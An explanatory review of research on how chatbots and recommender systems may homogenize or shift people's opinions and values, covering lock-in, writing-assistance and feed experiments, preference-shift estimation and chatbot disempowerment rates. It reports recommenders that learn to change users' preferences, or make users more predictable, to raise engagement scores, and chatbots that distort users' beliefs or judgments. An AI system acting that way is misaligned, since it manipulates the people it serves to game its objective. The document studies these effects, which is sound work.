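In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) measure the diversity of concepts in chatbot conversations with a score called lineage diversity. They arrange 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. For random pairs of concepts, they find the smallest branch that contains both and divide the number of concepts in the whole tree by the number in that branch. They then average these ratios. The score is 1 − log(average ratio) / log(tree size), so it is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a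 tree of a million concepts, if the smallest shared branch always holds 1,000, the average ratio is 1,000 and the score is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

A few exact repeats can lower this score a lot. If 99 pairs in 100 are unrelated and one is identical, the average ratio is about 10,000 and the score is only 0.33. Automated messages are therefore a serious problem. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations whose opening characters matched those of many others. Most of these probably came from software using the chatbot rather than from people.

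Stance classification comes closest to measuring opinions, because it sorts texts by whether they support or oppose something. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses five classifiers for each topic. Each one scores a text from 0 to 1 by comparing its embedding with the average embeddings of human-written texts for and against the topic. Researchers can then calculate the variance of these scores as they would for survey answers. But they have to choose the issues in advance, and a stance score leaves out people's reasons. A classifier built from human texts may also misclassify AI-written ones, so people should check a sample of both.

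### How texts can converge when nobody changes their mind

Opinions can appear to converge when more people are simply writing about the same topic. Suppose pairs of posts on the same topic have an average similarity of 0.6, and pairs on different topics 0.2. If posts are divided equally between two topics, the overall average is 0.40. If an election then shifts 90% of posts onto one topic, the average rises to 0.53, although posts on each topic are as varied as before. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing only posts on the same topic and giving each topic a fixed weight.

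Changes to a platform can also make posts more alike without anyone changing their mind. A shorter length limit removes details that made posts different. If people with unpopular views leave for another site, the remaining posts become more alike. Following the same accounts over time helps, as long as researchers also look at who left.

The hardest distortion to remove is a change in who or what writes the text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined peer reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference, where a detection tool classified 21% of reviews as AI-generated. Among papers with one review of each kind, the AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human ones 4.13. If models wrote a fifth of all reviews, the average score would rise by about 0.06 even if no scientist had changed their opinion of any paper. The AI-generated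 reviews also mentioned reproducibility far more often and clarity less often, so a researcher studying the texts might conclude that scientists' priorities had changed.

### Are model outputs alike?

Language models tend to produce similar outputs. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that models agreed with each other several times more than they agreed with human readers. None of the 18 model set-ups agreed with readers more than another reader did.

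*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews research from linguistics, psychology and computer science and traces the similarity to how companies train the models. A model learns to predict the next word, which favors common phrases and ideas over rare ones. Further training on people's ratings makes answers more helpful but less varied. The common phrases and ideas also lean toward those of English speakers and wealthier people, who wrote a disproportionate share of the training data. One study in the review found that AI-written college application essays resembled those of affluent applicants and varied less within each group.

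Asking a model to answer as different kinds of people widens the range of its answers. But according to Sourati and colleagues, those answers often reflect a group's average view and miss much of the disagreement within it. Researchers who use models to simulate a population could therefore mistake uniformity in the models' answers for agreement among people.

### Is assisted writing alike?

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI suggestions make people from different cultures write more alike. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favorite food, a favorite public figure and a favorite festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

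The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. A classifier identified the writer's country correctly 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which don't mention national dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The suggestions moved Indian writing toward American writing more than the reverse. For example, an Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while another writing with it described lights, sweets and family gatherings.

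The similarity result is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. The test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations, although only 118 people wrote the texts and each text appears in dozens of pairs. The classifier results support the same conclusion, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

In this experiment, Indian participants used a wider vocabulary with AI than without it, which closed the gap with the Americans. Individual texts can therefore become more varied in vocabulary while the differences between groups shrink.

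Abdulhai and colleagues studied whether AI changes the position a text takes. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Neutral essays were 69% more common among people who had the chatbot write much of the text than among those without access. But participants chose how much to use it, and people with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem. It would probably show a smaller effect, because lighter users wrote essays similar to those of people without access.

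Their second experiment avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three models revise them using the expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and moved the essays' embeddings in many directions, while the models' revisions were larger and mostly moved them in the same direction. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was not ready for self-driving cars. A model asked to correct the grammar reversed the first claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready.

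Part of this movement is stylistic, since the models also used fewer pronouns and more adjectives. If every essay shifts by the same amount in the same direction, the average changes but the essays remain as far apart as before, so researchers should report both the average shift and the spread after editing.

### Experiments in which variety survived or grew

How much AI reduces variety seems to depend on what people use it for. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), participants wrote metaphors. Those who received ideas from AI produced the least varied collection, but most of the variety remained when people came up with their own ideas and AI only polished the wording.

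The design of the AI system can also affect how alike people's writing becomes. In an earlier experiment, Doshi and Hauser found that giving writers AI-generated plot ideas made their stories more alike, raising similarity by 0.7 to 0.9 points from a score of about 90 for unaided stories. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas from AI personas that differed from one another. Similarity was 0.4 to 0.5 points lower with AI than without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The new experiment had only 97 writers, but its results would be hard to reconcile with a rise as large as the original one.

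In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked more than 800 volunteers to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a tire, after seeing some examples. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, people's ideas differed more from one another, and this variety also grew faster. This may be because ChatGPT brought in ideas from outside, while people in the comparison group saw only earlier participants' ideas and repeated each other. The volunteers only read AI ideas and did not ask AI to do the task for them. Many also came from communities interested in technology or creative work, so other people might respond differently.

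These experiments concern stories, metaphors and uses for tires, and the results may differ for opinions. Writers have little reason to defend a particular use for a tire, but they may resist a suggestion that contradicts their politics.

### Similar prose, more extreme opinions

Texts can become more alike in tone while the opinions in them seem further apart. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults about political proposals such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Each participant rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph to write another one, which the participant could edit. More than 10,000 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing that AI had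 written some of them.

Readers' impressions of the writers varied less on 22 of 29 attributes when the paragraphs were AI-assisted. For example, the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points, because AI made hesitant writers sound much more confident and hardly changed the others. But the same writers also seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions. A study that measured only tone would therefore have found homogenization and missed possible polarization in political positions.

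Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users of AI wrote more neutral essays, which seems to contradict Röttger and colleagues' findings. This may be because the models in Röttger and colleagues' study were given an opinion the writer had already stated, and produced more forceful arguments for it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether money leads to happiness may not have stated an opinion.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that the AI paragraphs gave a less accurate picture than the writers' own paragraphs. Yet writers preferred the AI paragraph 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs.

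Similar texts could still change the views of people who later read them. In a further experiment with almost 8,000 readers, AI-written paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale toward the paragraph's position than human-written ones did. This would not necessarily make readers' views more alike, because if AI makes both sides of a debate more persuasive, people who read opposite sides could end up further apart.

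### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues propose a way AI could make people's beliefs converge. A model learns from what people believe and repeats it to them. People treat the answer as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the next version of the model learns from these more confident beliefs. According to the hypothesis, the population eventually settles on a false belief that new evidence can hardly shift.

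In their mathematical model of this, people estimate an unknown number from their own observations and from an AI adviser. The adviser combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, so each person counts their own belief twice, once directly and once as part of the adviser's report. Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight the adviser gives each person's belief, and *b* the weight each person gives the adviser's belief, where 1 means as much weight as their own. If *n* × *a* × *b* is greater than 1, the group becomes confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

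This makes lock-in look almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users, but only if *a* stays the same as users are added. If the adviser takes an average, each person's weight is 1/*n*, so the *n* cancels out and lock-in occurs only if *b* is greater than 1, meaning that people trust the adviser more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups, and that fact-checking and other sources of information work against lock-in.

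Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four controversial topics. The agents' views converged near one extreme on every topic. In a simulation reported in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a language model instructed to be neutral pulled groups toward the middle instead. Neither simulation shows what people would do. Qiu and colleagues' agents all ran on the same language model, so some of their agreement may come from the similarity of that model's outputs.

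The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from Qiu and colleagues' analysis of WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 real conversations between 167,000 users and ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted concepts from the users' messages and focused on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

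They then checked whether the trend turned downward when the site switched to a newer version of a model. They reasoned that most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version caused it. On their main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches they could test. Other measures mostly showed the same pattern, though not always clearly. They also followed the most active 1% of users individually. Among these users, variety was lower after updates on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two.

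Three switches are too few to rule out that other events at about the same time caused the drop in variety, and Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why it happened. A new version may also be better at certain tasks, which would change what people use it for. More importantly, these measures cover the subjects people raise, not their opinions about them. If users ask more about abortion and less about euthanasia, variety can fall even if nobody's view of either has changed. A message may not express the user's opinion, for example if a student pastes in an essay question.

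### What is known about people's own views

Few studies measure people's own opinions before and after they use AI, and those that do often report how many people changed their minds rather than whether the group's opinions became more alike. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed an issue with a chatbot. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced. If equal numbers of supporters and opponents switched sides, the group would be as divided as before.

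The experiment by Rahman and colleagues described earlier comes closer, because it measured the spread of people's values, but half an hour is too short to show lasting convergence.

There is some evidence that AI's effects can persist after people stop using it, but this evidence concerns ideas rather than opinions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, had 61 students do creative tasks every day for a week and let about half of them use ChatGPT on the middle five days. A month later, all the students thought of uses for a sponge without help. The average similarity of ideas was 0.39 among former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others, although the two groups had started out almost equal. This could mean that people had absorbed ChatGPT's way of approaching such tasks. But the later result comes from one task and a small group of students, and similar ideas about sponges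 are weak evidence of similar values.

There is therefore strong evidence that model outputs are alike, and good evidence that some kinds of AI assistance make people's writing more alike. None of these studies shows a lasting convergence in people's own views.

### A study that would test whether views are converging

The missing study would collect opinions from the same people with and without AI, over a long enough period for their views to change. Röttger and colleagues already collected a private rating, an unassisted paragraph and an assisted one from each writer. A new study would mainly need to collect the rating and the unassisted paragraph again months later.

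Researchers could ask several thousand people to rate 20 issues, complete a values questionnaire and write a short paragraph about a few of the issues, in a room or on a device without access to AI. They would then randomly assign half of the participants to use a chatbot regularly to discuss and write about such issues, and ask the other half not to use one. Everyone would repeat the first session after three, six and twelve months. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) shows why these later sessions must also be unassisted. In its experiments, AI helped people during a task but might have left them worse at doing similar tasks alone.

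In these sessions, people should give their ratings before they write anything, because writing an argument can change what the writer thinks. Those in the chatbot group should write an assisted paragraph only at the end. For each issue, researchers would then calculate the variance and effective number of positions, and the average similarity of the paragraphs. The table shows how they could interpret the results. "Narrower" means narrower than in the group that didn't use AI.

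| Assisted paragraphs | Unassisted paragraphs | Private ratings | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | No difference | No difference | AI changes texts, not people |
| Narrower | Narrower | No difference | People have picked up similar phrases or arguments but hold the same positions |
| Narrower | Narrower | Narrower | People's views have become more alike |

Studies as small as those described above could not tell these outcomes apart. Detecting a 5% fall in the SD of ratings on one issue would take about 3,000 people in each group. Averaging the results across 20 issues would reduce the number needed, but by less than a factor of 20, because someone's answer on one political issue often predicts their answers on others.

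Even if the chatbot group's private ratings of a policy converged, their underlying values might be as varied as before, because the group might simply have learned the same facts. The values questionnaire could show whether this had happened. Researchers should also ask people to explain their ratings, since two people who both choose 60 out of 100 may have different reasons.

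## Measuring preference shifts caused by recommender systems

Most people write little online, but they choose what to watch and read many times a day, and platforms record these choices. The records are hard to interpret because a recommender system selects the options. A man who watches more football than last year may like it more, or the app may have shown him more of it. If the app's recommendations made him like it more, that is an induced preference shift. Researchers study such shifts by modeling users from their past choices, and by changing real people's feeds and questioning them afterwards.

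### Why a recommender can gain by changing its users

Companies often train recommenders to increase engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Suppose an app offers a woman ten videos a day. If it shows her the gardening videos she already likes, she watches six a day. If it shows her conspiracy videos, she watches only four a day for the first ten days, but then she acquires a taste for them and watches nine a day. Over 100 days, the gardening videos get 600 views and the conspiracy videos get 850.

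A recommender that maximizes immediate engagement would show her gardening videos. But many companies now use reinforcement learning, which adjusts software by trial and error to maximize total engagement over time. Such a system could end up showing her conspiracy videos, although no engineer intended it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content for them, or people who feel strongly about a subject may click more than people with mild interests.

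Short-sighted recommenders can also shift preferences. If a user clicks on gardening slightly more often than on cooking, the app shows her more gardening. She may then become more interested in gardening and click on it even more.

Developers can't always tell from a recommender's design whether it will change its users to improve its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a recommender that scores well when it predicts clicks accurately. It can improve its score by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. A system may not use the second method until developers change how they train it. The paper's remedy worked in simple test environments but not in its content recommendation experiments.

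### Estimating preferences that nobody can observe

Carroll's 2022 paper proposes a way to estimate, before a company launches a new recommender, how it would shift users' preferences.

The method represents a user's preferences as a vector, or list of numbers. In a simple version with one number for football and one for cooking, a user's preferences might be (0.6, 0.4). A football video is (1, 0) and a cooking video is (0, 1). To calculate how much the user values a video, the method multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results, which gives 0.6 for the football video and 0.4 for the cooking video. Nobody can observe the user's preference vector, so the method infers it from the user's choices.

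That inference needs a choice model, which is an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. In their tests, Carroll and colleagues assume that the chance of choosing an item is proportional to its share of the list on offer times e^(β × value), where β describes how consistently people choose what they value most. Offered one football video and one cooking video, the user above picks football 55% of the time if β is 1 and 69% if β is 4.

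Next, researchers train a neural network on records of what users saw and what they chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and the choice model uses this estimate to predict their next choice. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the real choices as closely as possible.

Researchers can then simulate a recommender that no one has used yet. They start with a real user's history and have the new recommender produce a list. The model draws a likely choice from the list and adds it to the history, and the process repeats. Many such runs show how the user's preferences would probably develop. A variant first estimates users' preferences when they joined, since the old recommender may already have changed those preferences.

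Finally, researchers compare the simulated preferences with "safe shifts", which are changes they are willing to trust. Carroll and colleagues suggest two. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural preference shift", meaning the way preferences would develop if the recommender picked items at random. They measure the distance between the induced preferences and the safe ones like this:

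D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · nₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ represents the user's preferences at that step under the recommender, and nₜ represents the safe preferences. E is the average over the choices the user might make, and Σ sums over the steps. The formula compares how much the user values what they chose with how much they would have valued it if their preferences had developed safely.

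Suppose a user always chooses football videos, represented as (1, 0). The recommender has shifted the user's preferences to (0.9, 0.1), while their natural preferences would have been (0.6, 0.4). The user therefore values each video at 0.9 instead of 0.6, a difference of 0.3 per step, or 3 over ten steps.

D leaves out changes in preferences for videos the user never chose, such as the fall in this user's interest in cooking from 0.4 to 0.1. D can also be negative. If the user grew tired of football and valued it at 0.4, the gap would be −0.2 per step, which could cancel out a positive gap elsewhere. Anyone monitoring a population should look at both sets of preferences as well as D.

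### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because they could check its estimates only if they knew the true preferences. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected to see. The researchers represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and users whose preferences lay in two regions of the circle chose more consistently. A recommender could therefore raise engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those regions.

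The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten choices each and used 7,500 of them for training. The table shows average results over a simulated run. The distances are differences between averages that Carroll and colleagues report.

| Recommender | Engagement | True distance from natural preferences | Distance estimated by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.7 | 3.7 | not reported |
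| Long-run | 7.5 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one and moved users more than twice as far from their natural preferences. Adding a penalty to its training nearly eliminated this shift but reduced engagement by 30%. Few companies would accept that loss voluntarily, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight.

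The trained model correctly identified which long-run recommender shifted users more. But it underestimated the large shift by more than half and overestimated the small one by a factor of two. That accuracy may be enough for choosing between two recommenders, but not for a risk register entry that gives the size of a shift.

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-run recommender would benefit from shifting users' preferences, and they note that not every real platform will be like this. The results show that the problem can arise and that the method can detect it in favorable conditions, but not how often real recommenders shift people's preferences or by how much.

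### Can the assumptions hold on a real platform?

The choice model is the hardest assumption to justify. A user with preferences (0.6, 0.4) and a β of 4 picks football over cooking 69% of the time, and so does a user with preferences (0.9, 0.1) and a β of 1. If an app introduced clearer titles that helped people find what they like, β could rise from 1 to 4. An analyst who still assumed a β of 1 would then conclude that users' preferences had moved from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1), even though they had not changed.

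Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce the same choices, but in their simulation the method still worked fairly well with a somewhat inaccurate choice model. They also found that an inaccurate choice model tended to predict choices less well, which could alert researchers. In the football example, though, both explanations predict the same choices, so researchers would get no such warning. Asking a sample of users how much they like football and cooking would help to distinguish the two explanations.

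The method also needs varied past data, because a new recommender may show people things that the old ones rarely did. Carroll and colleagues expect real platforms to have such data because these platforms have used many recommenders. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) partly supports this. It reports a five-week experiment at Netflix in which researchers randomly made certain kinds of titles more or less prominent, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The changes were about as large as those in the company's routine tests. Platforms therefore produce useful random variation, but mostly through small changes over short periods. Such data are a weak basis for predicting the effects of using a very different recommender for years.

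The random recommender is a questionable stand-in for having no recommender. Carroll and colleagues use random lists to approximate how preferences would develop if users could consider all the available content. But if 70% of an app's videos are about football, random lists will be mostly football too, and may make users keener on it. Video makers also tend to produce what the existing recommender promotes, so even a random selection reflects its influence. For social media, a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts is probably a better comparison.

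The user may also have wanted the departure from natural preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people often consent to a recommender changing their preferences, so systems should learn which changes users want. For example, someone might ask a music app to broaden their taste. The penalty on departures would discourage the app from doing so, but the shift could still be measured.

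Even a perfect estimate would describe preferences rather than values. Carroll and colleagues use "preferences" to mean whatever explains a person's immediate choices, and say this definition does not capture long-term preferences well.

### Experiments on real feeds

The best-known feed experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns both, collaborated with outside academics, who published the first results in 2023. In one, Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change detectably.

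Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For about half of them, Facebook gave lower priority to posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Such posts made up 36% of their feeds, compared with 54% in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other). For seven of the eight, the estimated effect was within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

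Behavior changed more than attitudes. Users interacted less with like-minded posts overall because they saw fewer, but they were more likely to interact with the ones they saw. This suggests their preference for such posts had not weakened.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that let them reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, without the platform's help during the 2024 election campaign. The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. In one part of the study, it then moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published the final version under a different title in 2025.

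People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects are uncertain, with plausible ranges that almost reach zero. The researchers measured these effects the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long they lasted. Reposts, likes and time spent on X did not change detectably.

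In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed. Among these users, switching to the algorithmic feed moved attitudes on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. Their partisanship and affective polarization did not change detectably.

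Switching to the algorithmic feed also made people use X more and made them more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching away from it had no detectable effect on attitudes or on the kinds of accounts people followed.

The 0.12 SD estimate may be too high. The comparison involved only about 1,200 people, and its margin of error implies that 0.12 SD was about the smallest effect it could reliably detect. When a study of that size finds an effect, the estimate is often too high by chance.

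*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments. For up to six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, using five methods such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news. Together, the methods reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. People spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X.

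| Experiment | Time with a changed feed | Effect on attitudes | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | None detected | Fewer interactions with like-minded posts |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | Feelings toward the other party moved by 2.1 to 2.5 degrees | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative after switching to the algorithm, none detected after switching away | More use of X and more conservative accounts followed after switching to the algorithm |
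| Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | Affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X |

None of the four studies reports an effect on values. Stray and colleagues came closest, finding that trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but trust is a belief about how others behave rather than a guiding principle. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants about their personal values before the experiment but left those questions out of the final survey. Repeating them would have taken a few minutes per person, although a study of that size could have detected only a shift of about 0.15 SD or more.

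### How much do the null results rule out?

The Facebook results are good evidence that a moderate change to people's feeds does not quickly transform their political attitudes, but they are much weaker evidence about slow changes. Nyhan and colleagues could have detected an effect of about 0.02 SD on affective polarization within three months. They would probably have missed a steady effect of 0.07 SD a year, which is ten times the average rate of change Lersch found in adults. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design can't capture effects that build up over years.

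If small effects built up steadily, longer experiments should find larger ones. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, a week of changed feeds moved feelings toward the other party by about 2 degrees. Stray and colleagues found that after up to six months, the gap between feelings toward the two parties had narrowed by only 1.5 degrees. The treatments and measures differed, so this comparison is rough, but it fits an effect that appears quickly and then levels off. Stray and colleagues also think they measured a stable effect, because users typically adjust to a changed feed within about three months.

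Another objection is that removing a recommender may not undo its earlier effects. Most people in the Facebook experiments had used its algorithm for years. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that an algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, whose posts they still see after switching it off. If so, an experiment that only switches the algorithm off would underestimate its influence. However, people who had chosen X's chronological feed may be easier to influence than other users. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, but couldn't rule this out.

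Other evidence suggests that changes in behavior can outlast a change to the feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which some users had reminder videos in their feeds for one week. The relative effect on night-time use of the app was 87% in the first week reported and still 22% in the last.

Effects that reach everyone at once are the hardest to detect. Suppose a recommender shifts its users' attitudes by 0.05 SD through what it shows them, and by another 0.10 SD because journalists, politicians and friends adapt to what it promotes. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people would find only the first effect, because the treated and control groups live in the same society and the second effect cancels out when they are compared.

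*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes, in discussing Guess and colleagues' experiment, that algorithms can change what people post in the first place. Stray and colleagues expect that their methods would reduce polarization more if a platform applied them to everyone. This is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it. Network effects could also work against a change, for instance if political activists found new ways to get attention.

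Neither side of this argument has much evidence about values. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, opinions about current events shifted but partisanship did not. Values are more general and would probably shift even more slowly. If they shifted by 0.01 SD a year, a two-year experiment would need roughly 20,000 to 25,000 people in each group to detect the total change of 0.02 SD, assuming that each person's answers at the start and end correlate at 0.7. Such an experiment would be about twice the size of Nyhan and colleagues' study and eight times as long.

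### The data needed for routine monitoring

A single experiment can't show whether a platform's influence is growing. That requires the same data every year, most of which only the platform has.

| Data | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| What a random sample of users saw, in what order | Choices mean little without the options |
| What those users clicked, watched, skipped and followed | To estimate their preferences |
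| Dates and descriptions of changes to the recommender | To see whether preferences shifted afterwards |
| Results of the company's own randomized tests | To separate the recommender's influence from other causes |
| A small, randomly chosen group with a simpler feed for a year or more | To estimate how preferences develop without the usual recommender |
| What people posted, and how much of it the platform offered to users | To detect changes in the content itself |
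| Records of who joined and left | To avoid mistaking a change of users for a change in users |
| Repeated answers to a values questionnaire, linked to the other data with consent | To find out whether values changed as well as choices |

Independent researchers can collect some of this data themselves. Stray and colleagues used an extension to record 196 million items that their participants saw and 84 million likes, shares and other actions. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on phones. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mainly on participants' reports that they had kept to the assigned feed.

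Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to request much of the missing data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator with a specific project. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The detailed rules have applied since 29 October 2025. They give examples of data researchers can request, including individual users' histories of what they saw and did, data used to personalize recommendations, and the results of tests of new features. Researchers who meet a shorter list of conditions can also get publicly accessible data, such as posts.

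The project must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures against them. These risks, which platforms must also assess themselves, include harm to public debate, elections and mental well-being. A change in values is not on the list, so applicants would need to connect it to a risk that is. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if the platform doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

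Article 40 gives researchers access to existing data for particular projects, not for continuous monitoring. They can't use it to make a platform survey its users or keep a group on a simpler feed. However, Article 38 requires the same platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Researchers could repeat Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on other platforms by paying randomly chosen volunteers to use that version for a year. They could give everyone a values questionnaire at the start and end, and use Article 40 to request records of what the volunteers saw.

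## Measuring influence on values in chatbot conversations and companion use

A recommender's records show what people chose but rarely why. Chatbot logs contain more, because people describe their problems, ask what they should do and sometimes come back to say how it went. Companies use these logs to estimate how often conversations become worrying. But a log holds only what someone typed in one conversation, so researchers have to follow the person over time to find out whether their values changed.

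### From 1.5 million conversations to a rate

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that make disempowerment more likely.

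The table shows the three kinds of potential, with Anthropic's example of a person deciding whether to quit a job.

| Potential | What it means | Example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot could give the user a false picture of the facts | It misleads the user about their suitability for other jobs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments over to the chatbot | The user starts to put job titles above the creative work they care about | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
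| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | The user sends a cover letter that leaves out their real motives | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

To get these rates, Sharma and colleagues first had a small model discard conversations with little relevance, such as requests for code, which left 110,233, or about 7%. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then followed written instructions to grade each remaining conversation on each kind of potential. For value judgments, asking once whether it was wrong to ghost someone after three dates counts as mild, while asking "Do you think I'm a good person?" more than 40 times counts as severe.

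If a conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion, the model also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret. It then wrote short descriptions of what the chatbot and the user did, and software grouped similar descriptions and summarized each group. This let the researchers study patterns without reading private conversations. In one group, people repeatedly asked whether a partner's behavior was manipulation, accepted Claude's verdicts, and ended relationships because of them.

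Each rate is the number of conversations with a given grade divided by all 1.5 million, including the discarded ones. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, where this rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily (0.00076 × 100,000,000). The same calculation for value judgments gives about 48,000.

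These are numbers of conversations, not people, and one troubled user could account for dozens. The calculation also applies Claude's rate to a different chatbot, although Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between companies. One reason is that users of different chatbots talk about different things. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of Claude's traffic. A company whose users did less coding would have a higher overall rate even if its chatbot gave the same answers.

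### How far can we trust the grades?

Sharma and colleagues compared the model's grades with human ones for 50 conversations on seven scales. Three scales covered the kinds of potential, and four covered "amplifying factors", such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. The grades matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time.

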